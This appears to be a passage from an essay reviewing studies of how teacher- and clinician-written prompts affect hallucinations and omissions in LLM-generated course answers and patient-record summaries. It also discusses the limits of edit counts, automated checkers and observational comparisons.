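*Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (Fu and Hiniker, 2025) covers the first three weeks of what appears to be the same course. Fu and Hiniker excluded three students who had copied wording from the instructor's assignment sheet into the chatbot for every reading. That made sense in a study of how students think, but these three were the only students known to have used a teacher's words as prompts. Comparing the chatbot's answers to them with its answers to the other students would have been a small test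 of instructor-supplied prompts.

Fu and Hiniker recommend that instructors configure the tool themselves, so that its guidance fits the aims of the course. Students would then not need to remember a checklist, because the instructor's directions would apply even when a student typed only three words.

### Building the teacher's instructions into the tool

Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026), in *Stan*, describe an assistant built for a thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. It answers a student's question in four steps:

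1. The software picks out the technical terms in the question, using both fixed rules and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.
2. It looks up those terms in the textbook's own index, which has about 1,500 entries.
3. It gives the language model the five best entries, with their page numbers and the titles of the chapters and sections.
4. The model writes a short answer, under instructions to use only this material, to cite pages and never to invent a chapter or section number.

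Furst and Venkateshwaran print the answer to "Explain fugacity". Its page numbers and section titles all match the index entries given to the model. But the answer opens by defining fugacity as "a measure of the tendency of a component to escape from a system". The model had received no text from the book, so it must have taken this definition from its training. It therefore broke the rule to use only the supplied material, in the developers' own example. The definition is close to the standard one, and a student would naturally attribute it to the textbook.

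The same project produced a clear case of fabrication caused by too little text. Stan also analyses lecture transcripts for the instructor, and each transcript is about 13,000 tokens long. The software that ran the model had a default context window of 2,048 tokens, so the model received only about the first 15 per cent of each lecture. Its output was correctly formatted and looked plausible, but included exam problems and sets of questions and answers that the model had invented. The only clue to the truncation was that an analysis took about 2 seconds instead of 60. These failures stopped when the developers raised the window to 16,384 tokens.

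Here a longer input reduced hallucination because the shorter one lacked the evidence. Any software that shortens a document without telling the user creates the same risk, and a well-organised summary gives the user little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Other failures came from the instructions. The developers' template showed the format for a timestamp as "H:MM:SS", and the model copied those letters into every timestamp for all 35 lectures. Replacing them with a realistic example solved the problem. In another task, a single prompt told the model to find the questions people had asked in a lecture, classify them and keep the important ones. The model returned exactly eight questions, with made-up timestamps, for each of 26 lectures, and between 64 and 108 questions for five others.

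The developers then split the job into two prompts. They used the first to request candidate questions with word-for-word quotations from the transcript, and the second to have the model choose from that much shorter list. The totals then varied from 2 to 15 questions per lecture, as one would expect from real classes. The model still made some errors, such as attributing the instructor's questions to students.

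The instructor also gave the speech recognition software a prompt listing course terms. Before this, the software had transcribed "fugacity" as "GASB". The prompt fixed that error, but the software still transcribed "Helmholtz" as "compulse". Common terms probably didn't need the prompt, since the university's general-purpose system transcribed "entropy" 329 times in six lectures and the prompted software transcribed it 331 times.

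Furst and Venkateshwaran measured a hallucination rate only for these speech transcripts. In one early transcript, 6.4 per cent of the segments were phrases the software repeated by mistake, including "Elizabeth" 37 times in a row. After several changes to the settings, the figure for the whole term was 0.02 per cent. They did not measure how often students received a wrong answer.

### A teacher who checks each answer

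A teacher can also review every answer before students see it. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025), in *Oversight in Action*, tested this in the discussion forum of a programming course at the University of Auckland. When a student posted a question, the instructor could ask GPT-4 for a draft reply, add instructions for that question, and attach course materials or earlier forum posts. The instructor then edited the draft and published it.

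The instructor used the tool for 95 of 253 posts in six weeks. More than half of the published drafts needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits were deletions. Drafts requested without added instructions were often unsatisfactory, and the instructor would delete them and try again with more specific guidance. This suggests the instructions helped, at least in the instructor's judgement, but Qiao and colleagues did not count how often.

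The number of edits is an unreliable measure of the model's errors. The instructor deleted correct material that was too long, and sometimes requested a draft only to replace it with a personal message under the same anonymous name. Both add to the count even when the model made no mistake. The count also omits drafts that the instructor threw away and errors that the instructor missed. The instructor was most likely to miss an error when using the tool instead of a web search to find an answer they didn't know.

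Edit counts can be a misleading measure of a summary's accuracy, as one hospital study shows. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a trial of AI-written summaries of patients' hospital stays, covering 100 admissions. The trial appears to be the one that Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) published as *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

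One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes. The forum instructor may have been more careful, or programming errors may be easier to spot, but nobody has independently checked the 95 published answers.

Qiao and colleagues also cite a randomised trial, with more than 900 tutors, of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests expert-like guidance to human tutors during lessons. Students whose tutors had the system were more likely to master their topics, and those with lower-rated tutors gained most. This is good evidence that guidance based on teaching expertise can improve learning. But it doesn't show how accurate the suggestions were, because a tutor can ignore a bad one and a student can learn a topic despite a few errors.

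### Revising a prompt with doctors as judges

In medicine, researchers have counted errors more thoroughly. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments on notes of medical consultations, most of them written by GPT-4. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, nearly all from mock appointments with a family doctor. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The study classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

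The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 per cent) and judged 84 of them major. They marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 per cent) as omissions and judged 286 of them major. Fabrications were the most common type of hallucination. Another 56 sentences negated something established in the consultation, for instance by recording that a patient did not have a symptom they had.

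The two percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. An average transcript had 110 sentences, many of which no doctor would put in a note, while an average note had 29. There were 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, so omissions were about nine times as common. Asgari and colleagues stress that 44 per cent of hallucinations were major, compared with 17 per cent of omissions. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

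The study also tested successive versions of the prompt. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for three of these versions. The dash marks a figure that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Errors in 25 notes | First structured prompt | Facts extracted before writing | Revised structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 | – |
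| Major omissions | 24 | 47 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 | 74 |

The first structured prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. The revised version dropped that warning and added a more detailed template that described what belonged under each heading. It also included instructions to write "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a problem, to use specific terms and exact quantities, and to record important negative findings such as the absence of a fever.

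The drop in major hallucinations from four to one could easily be luck. If five errors fell at random between two equally good prompts, they would split at least that unevenly 37.5 per cent of the time. The drop in omissions is larger, so it is unlikely to be luck, but too many instructions changed at once to know which helped. The request for negative findings is a plausible candidate, because a summary can easily leave them out.

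Extracting a list of facts before writing the note made every count worse and increased major errors compared with the original baseline prompt. The consultations were short enough for GPT-4 to process at once. Like merging summaries of a short text, the extra step probably gave the model another chance to lose or distort information without making the task easier.

In a separate series of four prompts, the model had to put its notes into a fixed data format for electronic records. Between the first and last versions, major omissions fell from 61 to none, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and hallucinations from four to three. The main additions to the prompt were rules on writing style and limits on which headings the model could use. In both series, better instructions clearly reduced omissions, but there were too few hallucinations to show a similar effect.

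The overall rate of 1.47 per cent is an average across very different experiments. The fact-extraction experiment accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another experiment started from a deliberately faulty note, and a third used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The researchers revised their prompts after seeing the results on these 25 mock consultations, so the best prompts may do less well with new patients. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which had used the baseline prompts in its product.

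*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which had tested their systems on data from an outside institution or population. A hospital can't assume its own rate will be near the bottom of that range.

### Summaries of whole patient records

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that loads a patient's record, which can cover many years, into a language model's context window. A doctor can select the types of document and the period to include, then ask questions or request a summary. If the material is too long for the model, the software splits it and processes the parts separately.

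In the first three months after the tool's general release, about 65 per cent of queries involved at least 120,000 tokens, more than the inputs in nearly all the controlled experiments on summarisation. An automatic check of 719 summaries found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

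Staff who read some of the errors from an earlier pilot found that the model had mostly put events in the wrong order, confused test values, or attributed actions to the wrong person. It had sometimes misstated the purpose of a patient's care, such as by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. Errors like these connect details from the record wrongly, so a doctor who searches for each fact separately may find them all and still miss the error.

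Shah and colleagues do not break their results down by record length, and their checker would make such a breakdown hard to interpret. It split each summary into 500-character passages and compared each one with up to 200 passages of the same size from the record. Those 200 passages contain at most 100,000 characters, or very roughly 25,000 tokens, which is about a fifth of a 120,000-token record and a much smaller share of a longer one. If the relevant passage was not among them, the checker would mark a true claim as unsupported. This is more likely with a long record, so the measured error rate could rise with length even if the summaries were equally accurate.

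The checker could also undercount errors, because it described the problems in each summary passage in one or two sentences and a second prompt counted errors from those descriptions. A passage with five errors might add only two or three to the count.

A tool in another hospital system selects a small part of the record instead. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells health AI, summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into the record software of a group of seven hospitals. It used an average of 5.8 per cent of the available notes for each summary.

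To measure accuracy, the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and had an AI system check them. It flagged 11.79 per cent as hallucinations, so the "twelve percent" in the headline is a share of units, not of summaries. An average summary had about 60 units, with about seven flagged.

In a test on five summaries, the checking system agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 units (96.95 per cent). If it was equally accurate on the other summaries, the true rate would be between about 8.7 and 14.8 per cent, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or missed errors. Five summaries are limited evidence for that assumption, but if the figure holds, the checker is much more accurate than those in the older benchmark studies.

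The share of notes used is harder to interpret. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a tool could leave out many of them without losing much, but it could also leave out the only note that records an allergy. For the Tarnbridge report, 5.8 per cent would be about 23 of 400 pages, and page 212 might not be among them. Yesil Science describes the tool as ignoring more than 94 per cent of the record, but judging the harm would require counting the important facts that appear only in the unused notes.

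The tool's output also varied. When it summarised the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs. Some of this variation may be harmless, since two accurate summaries can include different facts. But a doctor who relies on a single summary cannot know what another would have included. In a survey, 97.8 per cent of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9 per cent felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

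### Questions written by specialists

Some medical tools use a close equivalent of the instructor-supplied prompt. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a fixed set of questions about patients with heart failure. The model extracts the answers from the record, then writes a summary in which key details link back to the original documents. In a small pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed records faster, and their accuracy did not fall.

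This system extracts information before writing, as the unsuccessful version in Asgari and colleagues' study did. But it has a list of things to look for and a much longer source to search, so the extra step is more useful here. The links also let a doctor check a claim without reading the whole record. The pilot measured how well physicians did their work, which doesn't show whether the summaries were accurate, because physicians can catch errors in a summary.

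Involving specialists does not guarantee a useful result. Before releasing ChatEHR, the Stanford team tested two fixed prompts. One summarised patients' histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic, and doctors could use two-thirds of the summaries. The other drafted shift summaries for nurses, based on a description of the ideal note for a patient with chest pain, and only one in eight was usable. The nurses' version had to combine measurements, medicines and test results from a single shift, so the problem may have been retrieving the right data more than the wording.

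Another Stanford pilot used a tool with built-in checking. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the tool drafted a summary of each patient's hospital stay, refined it, checked it for hallucinations, and linked every statement to its source. The doctors could then use, edit or ignore the draft. The time they saved was not statistically significant, although two-thirds felt the tool had saved them time. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about users' impressions of accuracy too.

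### What observation can show about causes

ChatEHR's summaries had 2.33 unsupported claims on average, compared with about seven for Epic IP Insights. ChatEHR supplies far more of the record, but this comparison does not show that supplying more of the record prevents hallucinations. The two tools also differ in their models, prompts, patients and checkers, and probably in the length of their summaries, and any of these could explain the gap.

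Comparisons within one hospital can also mislead. Doctors at Stanford could rate each answer with a thumbs up or down, though only about 5 per cent of users gave any ratings. When doctors phrased a request for a patient's history as a question, 77.3 per cent of ratings were positive, compared with 67.3 per cent when they asked for a summary. Questions may work better, but doctors may also ask them about simpler cases, or expect more from something called a summary.

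The choice of cases can even make a better prompt look worse. Suppose that a specialist's prompt reduces errors by a fifth for every kind of record, but doctors mostly save it for difficult patients with long records. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Errors per summary | Short records | Long records | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.0 (80 summaries) | 4.0 (20 summaries) | 1.6 |
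| Specialist's prompt | 0.8 (20 summaries) | 3.2 (80 summaries) | 2.7 |

The specialist's prompt does better on both short and long records, but its overall average is much worse because it handled most of the long ones. A hospital that saw only the last column would abandon it. Reporting results separately by record length would solve this problem, but other differences between patients could have the same effect.

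Observations are much stronger evidence when someone changes one setting and runs the same material again. The developers of Stan enlarged the context window but kept the same lectures and model, and the invented exam problems disappeared, so there is little doubt that the smaller window had caused them. Asgari and colleagues also reused the same consultations but changed many instructions at once, so their results support the revised prompt as a whole and not any single part of it.

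Assigning prompts at random solves the problem of people choosing their own. A teacher could do this with the Tarnbridge report. The software would give half the class a summary produced with the plain prompt "Summarise this report", and the other half one produced with the teacher's prompt about what the Mill Street trial could and could not show. Both would use the same model and the full text. Because repeated summaries of the same source can differ so much, each student should receive a newly generated one. People who know the report, but not which prompt produced each summary, would then count the unsupported claims and check whether Adeyemi's warning was included. Before seeing the report, the students could mark anything they doubted, which would show how many errors they could catch on their own.
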